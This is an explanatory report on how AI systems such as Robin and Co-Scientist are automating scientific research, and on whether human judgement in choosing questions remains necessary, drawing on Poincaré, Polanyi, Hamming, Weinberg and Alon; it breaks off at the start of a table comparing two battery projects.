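# Human judgement and civilisational wisdom when scientific research is automated

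## What it means for scientific discovery to become industrial

In automated research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some of the thinking as well as some of the labour. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, plan experiments, write code and analyse data. Laboratories have long used machines to measure and calculate, but since about 2024 systems built on large language models (programs that learn from very large bodies of text) have been able to do work that used to need a trained scientist, and a company can run thousands of them at once. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were working at any given time in August 2026 on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

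Industrialised research is carried out at scale by dividing, standardising and increasingly automating the work, so that capital limits output more than individual researchers do. Parts of science have worked this way for well over a century. How much room industrialisation leaves for people depends on which parts of a research project it reaches.

### The stages of a research project

A project has roughly five stages:

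1. **Choosing the question:** deciding which problem to study at all, before anyone has fixed a method.
2. **Designing the experiment:** deciding what to try on that problem, and what outcome would count for or against the idea.
3. **Carrying it out:** doing the work at the bench or on the computer, and recording what happens.
4. **Interpreting the result:** working out what the data show, whether they are sound and whether they matter.
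5. **Deciding what to fund or drop:** spreading people, money and machine time over projects, and ending some of them.

Real projects loop through these stages, often several times a week. In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result, and said that coming up with hypotheses is quick and implementation is time-consuming, though both are crucial.

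The third stage takes most of the hours and needs the least judgement about what is worth doing. The other four stages each need a different kind of judgement, which this report calls question choice, experiment choice (which includes knowing when to stop), recognition, and organisational judgement. People in AI laboratories also talk about "research taste", the ability to pick problems worth solving, choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A machine could do nearly all the hours of work on a project without exercising any research taste, or it could supply much of the taste while people still did the pipetting. Something close to the latter happened in one of the best-known recent cases.

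### What makes production industrial

Accounts of industrialisation usually start with the division of labour among the pin-makers in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and ten of them made thousands of times more pins than one untrained man could make alone. Factories also came to rely on standard parts, so that any piece fits any machine and any worker can replace another. They ran at a scale that paid for expensive equipment, and their owners could buy machines to do work that had once required a craftsman's skill.

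As a rough test, a laboratory is a factory if doubling its budget would nearly double its output even when it can't hire anyone brilliant, and a workshop if its output would barely change.

Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, which opened in 1876, was partly industrial. Edison employed machinists, glassblowers, chemists and a mathematician, Francis Upton. To find a lamp filament, his staff carbonised one material after another, including thousands of plant fibres, and timed how long each glowed. But Edison had already decided what kind of filament they were looking for, based on the cost of copper wiring. A lamp that uses power *P* at resistance *R* draws a current of √(*P*/*R*), and the supply wires waste power in proportion to the square of that current. At the same power, raising the resistance a hundredfold cuts the current to a tenth and the waste in the same wire to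 a hundredth, so a city could use thin, cheap wires. Edison therefore wanted a high-resistance lamp when most of his rivals were building low-resistance ones. He chose the question and the specification, his backers chose to fund the work, and his staff tested the materials.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went much further. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, mostly in construction and in the plants. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many straight from high school, operated the machines that separated uranium isotopes. They kept the needles on the control panels within a set range, and nobody told them what the needles measured. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, recalled in his memoir that the women beat a team of physicists in a production race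 because the physicists kept stopping to find out why a dial had flickered.

General Leslie Groves, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few committees kept control of the major decisions. They paid for several routes to bomb material in parallel, since nobody knew which would work. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors fissioned spontaneously far too often for the gun-type bomb that Los Alamos had planned. A small group recognised what the measurement meant, and even fewer people had the authority to act on it. Within months Oppenheimer had dropped that design and reorganised the laboratory around implosion.

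Of the three cases, the Human Genome Project (1990–2003) looks most like a factory. Twenty centres in six countries used rows of automated sequencers to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, to a common standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters. The question was fixed once, at the start, despite objections in the 1980s from many biologists who thought the plan was dull and would take money from small laboratories. A handful of agency heads and centre directors then managed the work, leaving others to interpret the sequence. They put mapping before sequencing, agreed in 1996 to publish new data within 24 hours, and brought forward a rough draft after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first.

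All three efforts had a target that someone could state in a sentence, which makes them a skewed sample, since much of science has no such target. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. Industry absorbed the third stage and some routine parts of the second and fourth. Decisions about which question to pursue and what to drop became more concentrated, because each one now committed more people and money. If AI systems only continued this pattern, they would be comparable to better sequencing machines. But they also design experiments and interpret results, which is new.

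### Robin, stage by stage

Robin is a research system from FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit. *Nature* published papers on Robin and on Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist on the same day in May 2026, alongside an editorial titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*. Robin and Co-Scientist are both multi-agent systems, in which AI agents with different tasks and tools pass work to one another. Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These models date from early 2025, so Robin's results are weak evidence of the limits of newer ones.

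People chose the question that Robin worked on. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to know whether a simple workflow of three agents could produce and validate a new idea for a treatment. They describe Robin as applicable to any human disease, so a person chooses the disease. They chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

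Robin did most of the design. An agent called Crow reviewed the literature, and Robin hypothesised that boosting phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina and engulfs debris, might help. A second agent, Falcon, evaluated molecules that might boost phagocytosis.

People did the bench work, here and in every later round. They tested ten of the candidates on cells in culture.

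A third agent, Finch, analysed the data and found that one compound, Y-27632, which blocks a family of enzymes called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed sequencing the RNA of treated cells to see which genes had become more active. People ran the sequencing, and Finch picked out *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, calls this a clue, not proof of how the treatment works. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs based on the first results, and people tested those too. The best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use to treat glaucoma. Clinical Laboratory International reported that human analysts who worked through the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions.

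Rodriques and colleagues set the goal, stopped when they judged that they had reached it, and wrote up the result. A drug company or a public funder will have to decide whether to fund trials of ripasudil for this disease.

Accounts differ on how much of this work Robin did itself. Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices, data analyses and main figures autonomously, and that the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The Greek news site Dnews says nearly the opposite about the two *Nature* studies together, reporting that people stepped in at every stage, assessed hypotheses, checked results and corrected misreadings. Neither account settles the question, because the first comes from the people who built Robin and the second is a journalist's summary that doesn't separate the two systems. But they conflict less than they seem to.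 FutureHouse's claim covers the second and fourth stages, not the choice of disease, and Robin could have done the analyses even if people checked them.

The speed is harder to accept as stated. Dnews reports the team's estimate that the process ran about 200 times faster than a conventional one. But Rodriques and colleagues say the whole project, from the first idea of Robin to the submitted paper, took two and a half months, and 200 times that is more than forty years. The estimate presumably covers only the reading and analysis, not the laboratory work.

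The FutureHouse team told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that as far as they knew nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease before. They also conceded that the idea was no "move-37" moment, referring to a move by the program AlphaGo that startled professional Go players in a 2016 match. Some readers found the proposal obvious in retrospect. They may well be right, but that wouldn't count for much against Robin, since the same is true of plenty of useful drug research. All the evidence for the proposal so far comes from cells in a dish.

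The system described in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) divides the labour differently and leaves more of the choosing to people. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another groups similar ones together to keep the search from concentrating on a few ideas. A "reflection" agent acts as a peer reviewer. A ranking agent runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses and rates each hypothesis much as chess federations rate players. Other agents rework the winners and write up a proposal, and a supervisor agent plans the work. The tasks are divided as in Smith's pin workshop, except that every worker is the same underlying model, Gemini, in a different role.

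The proposal then goes to a scientist. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, expert oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's proposals and selected which ones to test, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026). Researchers then tested the selected compounds on four leukaemia cell lines. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against a line called KG-1a and less active against two others, as Thakur recounts. Because the oncologists chose what to test, the laboratory results measure the combined performance of Co-Scientist and the oncologists, not the quality of Co-Scientist's own ranking.

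### How much research AI systems now do

Robin and Co-Scientist are demonstrations. The companies that build AI models have gone furthest in using them for daily research, mostly on AI itself. Two of these companies published figures in September 2026, but the figures are self-reported, and the companies defined what they measured differently.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on the US government's database of occupations. It sorts more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it, though Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises,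 corrects and approves. At level 5, it works autonomously.

Anthropic used the scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. Anthropic is therefore grading its own automation, and using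 the product in question to do it. Claude's share has probably risen since February, but the exact figure depends on how the company divides the work into tasks and how much weight it gives each one.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people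 make the decisions, because the measure counts text, and a decision to drop a project takes only a short sentence, whether a person or an agent writes it.

Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and let it interview staff. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes about four-fifths of the present speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Some employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR also found that researchers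 used the models mainly as assistants. This finding fits the index better than the headline does, because the index places only a quarter of the work at "leads" and so about three-quarters below it. But METR's estimate rests on Anthropic's own benchmarks, which cover easily checked tasks and may overstate the gain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful.

Anthropic's accounts may provide the most telling number for defining industrialised research. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company values its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value overtook monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. Customer prices differ from what the usage costs Anthropic, so its actual spending on Claude may have overtaken staff costs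 later or not at all. The growth in Claude use relative to staff costs is still what one would expect as research becomes industrial.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources. It cites Edison's line that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and observes that the perspiration is becoming automated. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the tools, but it also says that people are still better, for now, at choosing problems worth working on, telling sound results from doubtful ones and seeing when to give up on an approach. OpenAI similarly says that its people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

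The companies with the most automated research still describe a small group of people making the choices, as Groves and Oppenheimer did, over a workforce that grows with the budget. This raises two questions. The first is what those people contribute, and whether any of it has to stay with them. The second is whether society outside the laboratory can go on choosing good ends, foreseeing consequences, holding back when it should and correcting its mistakes when discoveries come much faster than they did in the Human Genome Project. The American agencies behind that project set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their budgets to study its ethical, legal and social consequences. The project took thirteen years, and Congress still did not pass a law against genetic discrimination until 2008.

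## The argument that research needs human judgement

Many scientists think that the people who direct automated laboratories can't be replaced. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Research succeeds only if someone judges well which questions to study, which results to trust and build on, and how to spread people and money over the work.
2. Automated systems lack that judgement.
3. So people remain necessary to research.

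The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that people have the judgement the systems lack. Some clearly do, but many capable scientists spend their careers on questions that lead nowhere. At most, the argument shows that research needs people with this judgement, not that any trained person is enough.

### Where the argument comes from

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued for the first premise in a 1908 lecture, *L'Invention Mathématique*, long before any machine could do research. He argued that anyone can combine known mathematical ideas in new ways, but that the possible combinations are infinite and nearly all of them are worthless. In his view, a creative mathematician makes only the useful ones, which reveal that long-known facts that seemed unrelated follow a common law.

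Poincaré's evidence was his own work. He spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. Then black coffee kept him awake one night, and by morning he had shown that they did. Later, as he stepped onto a bus during a geological excursion, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He guessed that an unconscious process tries a great many combinations and uses a feeling for mathematical beauty to select the few that reach consciousness. Mathematicians feel the rules of this selection but can hardly state them, so he concluded that no machine could do the job. He also admitted that the ideas selected are sometimes false, though nearly all of the false ones would have been elegant if true. Poincaré called this account a hypothesis, and it rests largely on his own memories.

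In *Problem Solving*, Michael Polanyi (1957), a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, treated the choice of a research problem as a risky investment. Before starting, an investigator has to guess how hard the problem is, compare that with the abilities of the people available, and decide whether a solution would be worth the talent, labour and money. A problem that is too hard wastes all three, but a safe one can too if gifted people spend years on mediocre results. Polanyi considered recognising a problem that is both solvable and worth solving to be a discovery in itself.

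Polanyi thought scientists make such estimates every day, fairly reliably, using tacit knowledge, the ability to do or judge something without being able to state the rules one follows. His best-known phrase for this, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without knowing how. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave cases closer to science. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to recognise it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects when 800,000 kinds are already known.

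Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, based career advice on this premise. In his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), he asked why so few scientists do lasting work when many others are just as clever. Over lunches with the chemists at Bell Labs, he asked them what the important problems in their field were, then what they were working on, and eventually why the two answers differed. He thought a problem was important only if someone had a way to attack it, so he excluded time travel even though its consequences would be enormous. He said the best scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to make progress on one.

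Hamming's advice may well be good, but the evidence for it is weak. He mostly studied people who had succeeded and asked what they had done. His stories seldom include scientists who pursued large problems and failed, though such cases would count against his advice.

### Four meanings of "lack"

Neither Poincaré nor Polanyi nor Hamming could compare people with a machine that did research. People can now, and much of the dispute has moved to the second premise. Those who assert it mean at least four different things:

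- The *capability claim* is that AI systems judge research worse than people do today.
- The *learning claim* is that no available training signal could teach AI systems to judge research well.
- The *stake claim* is that only a being for whom things matter can decide what is worth knowing.
- The *authority claim* is that people should decide what is studied even if machines judge as well or better.

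Experiments can settle the capability claim, but only for the models tested, and those change every few months. Researchers would give people and AI systems the same decisions, with the same information, before the outcomes were known, and score both later. They would need separate tests for questions, results and organisation, because a system could be good at one and poor at another. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that language models' proposals match human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans. People who think machines can carry out research but can't choose what to study would have expected roughly the opposite, although matching what other researchers do isn't the same as judging well. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that the capability claim is true of their own systems for now.

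The learning claim is harder to establish because it is about what can't be done. Failed attempts can't prove it, since someone could always try another signal, and one clean success would refute it. Its defenders therefore have to explain why the information isn't there to be learned.

Measuring a system's performance would not settle the claim that deciding what to research requires a stake in the outcome. Even if a system chose questions that led to better discoveries than any committee's choices had, a defender of the claim could reply that the system had only predicted what people would value and had not decided anything. Answering that reply would require an account of what deciding is, and perhaps evidence on whether anything matters to the system.

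The authority claim is about who has the right to decide, and skill alone doesn't give someone that right. An economist may know better than the voters which tax rate would raise the most money, but still has no right to set it.

The four claims are mostly independent, but the capability and learning claims are linked. If a system judged every kind of research as well as people do, both would be false, because the system must have learned to do so. Proof that machines can learn judgement would refute only the learning claim, since it wouldn't show that any present system has learned it. Neither result would affect the stake claim or the authority claim.

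The meaning of "necessary" in the conclusion depends on the meaning of "lack". If only the capability claim is true, people are necessary until the models improve, which could be next year. If the learning claim is true, they are necessary until someone finds a new source of training data or a new method. If the stake claim is true, they are permanently necessary, because without them nobody would be deciding anything. If the authority claim is true, research might succeed without them, but leaving them out would be wrong. So someone who said in 2024 that language models had poor taste, and now says that the models don't really care about the answer, has switched to the stake claim without defending the capability claim.

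### Whether cheap execution can replace choice

The first premise could be false even if the second is true. If trying an idea took very few resources, a laboratory could try every idea instead of choosing among them.

Suppose there are ten possible projects. One is worth 100, the other nine are worth 1 each, and nobody knows which is which.

- A random pick yields (100 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 10.9 on average.
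- A judge who finds the best project 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the others, yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4.
- Running all ten yields 109, with no judgement at all.

The judge is very valuable to a laboratory that can afford only one project, but becomes useless if the laboratory can run all ten for free. If each project costs *c*, running everything nets 109 − 10*c* and running only the judge's pick nets 60.4 − *c*, so it is better to run everything when *c* is below 5.4. When *c* is below 1, running everything beats even a flawless judge's pick, which nets 100 − *c*. A technology that cut the cost of a project from 20 to 2 would therefore make it better to run everything than to rely on the original judge, even if machines got no better at judging projects.

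The figure of 109 holds only if someone can tell which of the ten finished projects is the valuable one. If the ten results look alike, the laboratory can follow up only one, and its reviewers pick correctly 60 per cent of the time, its expected return will again be 60.4, for ten times the outlay. Running every project moves the judgement to after the experiments, when it is often easier because there are results to look at. Edison's staff could carbonise thousands of plant fibres because each trial was cheap and they needed only a clock to score it.

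Some problems have too many options for anyone to try them all. Polanyi illustrated this with Alan Turing's calculation that an ordinary sliding-square puzzle has 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements. Polanyi says that inspecting them at one a minute would take four million years, though the correct figure is about forty million. A computer that checks a billion a second would finish in under six hours, so for this puzzle fast computation has removed the need for insight. But the puzzle is only four-by-four, and with one more row and one more column the same computer would need about 490 million years. Research questions are even harder to search exhaustively, because nobody can list them.

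Other trials are too slow or too dangerous. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes, which would carry ions between a battery's electrodes. A quantum-mechanical calculation on one candidate takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability. Trying to make the material can take months. A laboratory that has a million machine-generated candidates but can attempt only fifty syntheses a year must still choose which ones to make. Where trials are dangerous, even a large budget doesn't help. If one of the nine minor projects in the example could start an epidemic, and its value is −1,000 instead of 1, running all ten projects yields a total of −892.

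Trying everything also fails where there is no clear test of success. Mathematics has such a test, as Bisht and colleagues point out, because a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof) accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. But an electrolyte has to conduct well, stay stable against the electrodes and be possible to manufacture, and no single computable number captures all of these. Even after a synthesis is finished, someone has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence. AI research is often closer to mathematics in this respect. In April 2026, AI agents at Anthropic did much better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

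In June 2026, Anthropic made a different version of the objection, one that doesn't depend on trying everything. It answered the complaint that humans still choose the problems, and that this is the work that matters most, by arguing that AI seldom advances through sudden insight. There have been a few such insights, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), but they come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic said Claude is already good at.

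Whether this reply succeeds depends mainly on how unevenly value is spread across projects. In the example above, one project holds nearly all the value, and the judge does 5.5 times as well as a random pick. If the nine lesser projects were worth 20 each, a random pick would yield 28 and the judge 68, only 2.4 times as much. Anthropic in effect claims that AI research is more like the second case. That may be right, since progress in AI research often shows up quickly as a better score. But even if "most progress is incremental" when advances are counted, a few advances could still account for most of the value. Years of incremental work, for example, have consisted of improving the Transformer. Anthropic offers no measurement to show whether incremental advances also account for most of the value.

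It also argues that AI research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, because people could hand over everything except setting the direction. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes instantaneous, the whole can go at most 1/*s* times faster. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5 per cent, research could go at most twenty times faster, and at 9 per cent, about eleven times. Research would therefore be transformed even if people were still necessary, as the argument concludes they would be.

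One of Anthropic's own observations counts against the idea that choice becomes less important. Its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Automation lets a laboratory run a hundred projects where it used to run ten, but the laboratory must still choose if the same machines have raised the number of plausible projects to a thousand. The first premise therefore still holds in most fields, though it is weakest where trials are cheap, safe and easy to score.

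### Whether machines can learn judgement from records

Poincaré argued that no machine could apply the rules of good judgement, because they were too delicate to state. That was a reasonable inference about machines that follow written rules. Developers of language models, however, adjust them on very many examples until the outputs improve, and nobody has to state the rule. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi mentions that the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and that the resulting picture was only one clue among others. Programs can now recognise faces after training on labelled photographs, without anyone drawing up such a file.

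In *An Example of the Good Life*, published in the London Review of Books, the historian of science Steven Shapin remarks that scholars cite Polanyi on craft knowledge by convention, and that the citations don't show how much anyone reads him. Polanyi's texts support the learning claim less than his reputation suggests. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he explains that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up the rules of the art, including rules that the master doesn't know. So tacit knowledge does pass from one mind to another through examples.

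He also describes an experiment that looks a lot like machine learning. Psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but answered wrongly when asked to identify them. They had learned the distinction from examples and a signal, but could not state it.

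Polanyi would answer that the pupil has to make an intelligent effort to discover what the teacher couldn't say. Perhaps language models can't make that effort. If so, the obstacle lies in the learner, and the fact that masters can't state their rules is not evidence of a limit specific to machines.

The better version of the learning claim is that the records are incomplete. A human apprentice sees the master hesitate, distrust a reading and throw away a week's work, while journals print only the conclusion. Bisht and colleagues argue that the published literature leaves out which recipes need unwritten adjustments, which suppliers' reagents behave inconsistently, and which materials several groups tried and quietly dropped. More papers of the same kind wouldn't fill these gaps. Bisht and colleagues also cite work by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated research extended known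 results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis.

Their paper also contains the best evidence that this gap can be closed. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses. The model then chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. The chemists' knowledge of what fails may have been tacit, but the laboratory had recorded the failures, and a machine could learn from them. The task was narrow and had a clear outcome (the compound formed or it didn't), and the result is better evidence about choosing experiments than about choosing questions.

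*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model, Scientific Judge, trained to assess the likely impact of research, using citations as a signal of what the scientific community values. Scientific Judge then provides the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes ideas. The judge's skill carried over to papers from later years and to fields absent from its training. Its gains also held up when the papers being compared were matched for topic, date, authors and institutions, which helps rule out the possibility that it had simply learned that famous laboratories get cited.

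Still, citations measure what other scientists found useful or fashionable, so a model trained to predict them could learn to favour popular work over important work. Scientific Thinker was compared with other language models, not with scientists, and its ideas won on predicted impact, not on results from testing them. The result is strong evidence against the view that machines can learn nothing about taste from records. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can make the choices Hamming cared about most, which may look unpromising for decades.

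Bisht and colleagues don't defend the strong form of the learning claim either. They think autonomous AI scientists are possible, but only after changes beyond larger models and better tools, such as training against scientific simulations and keeping a record of every machine-generated hypothesis. Anthropic is also unsure. It says present training methods may never produce good research judgement, but also that taste may turn out to be like explaining jokes, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned. The comparison is only suggestive, because the internet is full of explanations of jokes, while a scientist's decision to drop a project often goes unrecorded.

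That is starting to change in the laboratories that use AI most. When researchers work through an agent, the software can log each attempt, including wrong turns, and Anthropic has already used records of its researchers' detours to test its models. Such logs are much closer to what an apprentice sees than a journal article is. So the strong learning claim is probably false, at least for choosing experiments. The weaker claim that published papers alone can't teach the judgement a bench scientist needs looks right.

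### Whether judging requires a stake

Polanyi also supports the stake claim. In *Problem Solving* he writes that something is a problem only if it puzzles and worries somebody. His example is a chess problem, which means nothing to a chimpanzee and may be too easy to puzzle a great master. He calls a problem an intellectual desire, and quotes Pavlov telling his pupils to eat, sleep and dream with their problems.

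The eye disease that FutureHouse's Robin worked on worries patients, and it evidently worried the people who chose it. As far as anyone knows, nothing worried Robin, which chose only how to pursue the goal people had set. Bisht and colleagues make the same point about batteries. A system can search for a material that conducts ions well, but it inherits someone else's decision to put conductivity ahead of recyclability or ease of manufacture.

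One objection is that human scientists also inherit their research problems. Doctoral students usually get theirs from a supervisor. Francis Upton calculated the properties of a lamp that Edison had decided to build. Polanyi himself observes that famous mathematical problems pass from one generation to the next. An argument that rules out machines because their goals are inherited would therefore rule out most scientists too.

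A defender can accept this and say that what matters is what people do with a goal once they have it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb, and left Los Alamos late in 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up its effort. He had inherited the goal, tested it against something he cared about, and dropped it. A system that only optimises what its users specify can't do that, but some AI systems refuse tasks or question their instructions because their developers trained them to. The defender will say that this disposition is inherited too, but people also inherit their conscience, from their parents, their teachers and evolution. The origin of a value therefore doesn't separate people from machines. The stake claim has to rest on something else, presumably on whether anything is good or bad for the system itself, which nobody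 knows how to test.

A system's lack of a stake in a problem may matter less than it seems. Polanyi holds that there are no problems without someone to be puzzled, but also that an observer can recognise a problem on another's behalf. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set his chimpanzees tasks that some could solve with effort and others couldn't, although he had no desire for the bananas they were trying to get. Crossword editors supply puzzles of steady difficulty to readers they have never met. In the same way, a system with no stake of its own might identify which questions matter to people with failing sight, and might do so better than a scientist who sees well.

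But Köhler only had to work out what one kind of animal wanted. Someone who allocates research money has to choose between patients with failing sight, people who need cheaper batteries and mathematicians who want a proof. Even if a system accurately predicted how much each group would value an answer, that would not settle how much weight each group should get.

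## Choosing which questions to study

Choosing between such different claims on research money takes some idea of what makes a question good. When the website Edge asked its contributors what questions they were asking themselves, the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams (1998) replied in *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* that he couldn't think of one worth sending. But he described the kind of question he wished for, which would be of great intellectual or practical interest and which he or somebody else would have some hope of solving.

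Polanyi and Hamming had both asked, more or less, that a question be answerable and worth answering. The questions people can answer change with their tools and skills. People disagree more about which questions are worth answering, because a question of great intellectual interest may have no practical use, and vice versa. Physicists argued about this in the 1960s, when some of them realised that governments could not go on paying for everything.

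### Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had grown out of the Manhattan Project. Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, predicted that science would eventually ask for more than society could give it, and that governments would then have to choose between fields as unlike as molecular biology and the science of metals. (The article had first appeared in the journal *Minerva* in 1963.)

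He proposed two sets of criteria. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* gives the internal ones as two questions: is the field ready for exploitation, and are its scientists really competent? People in the field can answer both. The external criteria come from outside the field, and Weinberg thought they counted for more:

- **Technological merit:** whether the research serves a technology that people want.
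- **Scientific merit:** how much the field helps and illuminates the sciences around it.
- **Social merit:** what the field contributes to human welfare and values.

Weinberg then graded five fields. He rated molecular biology highest, giving it an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics, the study of subatomic particles, had excellent people and plenty to do, but he thought its discoveries had little bearing on the rest of science and essentially none on technology or welfare. He minded this only because the field used a great deal of money and many brilliant people. He rated nuclear energy, the main business of his own laboratory, fairly highly.

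Victor Weisskopf, the head of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted the criteria but disagreed with the grade. He and Weinberg argued about it publicly in *Two Open Letters* in June 1964. Weisskopf argued that protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, so questions about their structure could hardly be remote from science. Relativity was also irrelevant to most other research, he wrote, yet its insight into space and time would have justified spending even more than high-energy physics was costing. Weinberg replied that relativity had cost little to discover, and he preferred to compare high-energy physics with quantum mechanics. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, whereas few scientists in the 1960s were waiting for results from particle accelerators.

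They disagreed very little about the facts. Weisskopf judged a discovery mostly by what it would change in our theories of nature, and Weinberg by what it would allow other scientists and the public to do. A question matters to theory if the answer would change which theory scientists accept or how they understand it, and it matters to people if the answer would change what they can do or avoid. A trial of ripasudil, the drug that Robin proposed for dry macular degeneration, would matter to patients whatever it showed, but would probably change little in biological theory. The discovery that some particle decays break mirror symmetry overturned a basic assumption of physics but had hardly any use elsewhere.

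### Alon's plot

Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, wrote *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) for students and heads of laboratories, whereas Weinberg wrote for governments. Alon places each possible problem on a graph with two axes. One is feasibility, measured by something like the expected time to finish, and the other is interest, the increase in knowledge that the project should bring.

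A problem can be crossed out if another is both easier and more interesting. Suppose problem A would take one year and rates 3 out of 10 for interest, B would take three years and rates 8, and C would take four years and rates 5. B is quicker and more interesting than C, so C can be crossed out. A and B both remain, because A is quicker but B is more interesting. Economists would say that they lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every count.

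The best choice along the front depends on how much weight the chooser gives each axis. Alon advises that a new graduate student should take an easy problem, for early encouragement, while a new head of a laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into smaller projects. He also makes newcomers to his laboratory wait three months before they commit to a problem.

He considers interest subjective, and suggests asking which problem one would work on if one were the only person on earth. That's a good way to find out what a scientist really likes, but it excludes everything Weinberg meant by social merit, because there would be nobody else to benefit.

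### Two battery projects

Suppose a laboratory that studies solid battery electrolytes can afford one of two projects. In the first, an AI system would generate candidate materials and rank them by predicted conductivity, and chemists would make the few ranked highest. In the second, the laboratory would try to explain how ions move through the solids it already has. Bisht and colleagues note that scientists don't yet fully understand this process. The grades below are illustrative.

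| | Screen for a better conductor | Explain how ions move |
|---|---|---|
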